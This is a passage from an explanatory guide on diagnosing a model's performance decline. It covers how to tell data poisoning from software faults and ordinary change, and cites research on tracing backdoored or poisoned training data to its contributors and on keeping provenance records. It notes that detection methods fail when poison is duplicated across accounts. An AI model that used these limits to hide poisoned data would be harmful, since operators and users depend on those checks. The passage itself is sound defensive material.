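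If the new model does worse on both old and new data, something went wrong in training. To find out whether the data or the software caused the problem, the engineer can train one model with the old software on the new data, and another with the new software on the old data. If only the first model does badly, the data are at fault, though the corruption may be accidental.

If both models fail only on new mail, the engineer can process the raw messages again with an earlier version of the preparation software. If the scores recover, that suggests the newer version is broken. If all four scores are normal but users still complain, the engineer should look for misdirected requests, slow responses, or worse results for a group too small to affect the average.

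When recalibrating or retraining a model fails to restore its performance, that is also evidence about the cause of the decline, but it may leave several explanations open. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detector that was trained on a testbed's records from 2015 and performed much worse on data from later years. Adjusting the detector's alarm level using 2017 data restored a low false alarm rate, but it no longer detected attacks effectively. The paper interprets this as indirect evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed. In one test, even recalibrated and retrained models detected only two of six attacks, and another likely explanation was incomplete network records, which, like a configuration change, do not involve poisoning.

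### Tracing bad data to its source

When the evidence suggests a problem with the training data, the engineer can compare sources such as user accounts, sensors or suppliers, and then retrain the model without the suspect batches. Removing data also shrinks the training set, so the engineer should compare this model with one trained without an equal amount of randomly chosen data. If performance recovers only when the suspect batches are removed, those batches caused the damage.

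If the model does not recover, the batch may still contain poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which presents a method for finding harmful training examples, cites experiments in which removing a random half of the manipulated data and retraining did not eliminate even a simple backdoor.

Removing one contributor at a time can fail in the same way. If two accounts supply the same poison, removing either one leaves the model damaged, so both look innocent. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found that in an idealised setting this method failed catastrophically when as few as two contributors had copies of the poison.

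Their alternative traces a single wrong answer back to the training examples that pushed the model towards it. It scores each contributor by combining the scores of their most relevant examples, so several contributors can receive high scores at once. The researchers report that it worked against ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers. These attacks were designed to cause particular wrong answers, so the results may not carry over to an attack that lowers accuracy generally.

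Attackers can also target the tracing method. Rose and colleagues assume that people who report a model's wrong answers are honest, but acknowledge that a malicious reporter could try to incriminate an innocent contributor. They therefore prioritize a low rate of false accusations, since an accusation could have legal consequences.

Telling an attack from ordinary change or a fault is much easier if the operator has recorded where each training example came from. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, proposes using these provenance records to defend against poisoning. The joint government guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends a cryptographically signed record to which entries can be added but never changed. The signatures make it hard for an attacker or an employee to cover up a change.

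Provenance records show where data came from, which can make one cause look much more likely than another. Bad examples suggest an attack if they all came from accounts opened in the same week, and a fault if they came from every source starting at the hour of a software update. But the records don't show why someone supplied the data. A single bad source could be a malicious customer, a careless one, or one whose account someone else has taken over.

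The operator can often restore service before knowing the cause, because going back to a sound version of the model and excluding the bad data works for an attack, ordinary change or a fault. The cause matters more for deciding when to resume retraining, because an attacker may try again from another account, while a repaired fault should not recur.
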